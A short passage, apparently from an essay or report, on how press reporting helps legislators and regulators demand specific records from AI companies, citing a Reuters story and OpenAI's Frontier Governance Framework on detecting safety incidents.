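Reporters can also tell officials what to ask about. The two members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could ask about similar cases only in general terms. The Reuters story named a website and gave dates, so anyone with the power to demand records knew which ones to request. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, lists "notification from regulators or the press" among the ways the company itself may detect a safety incident.
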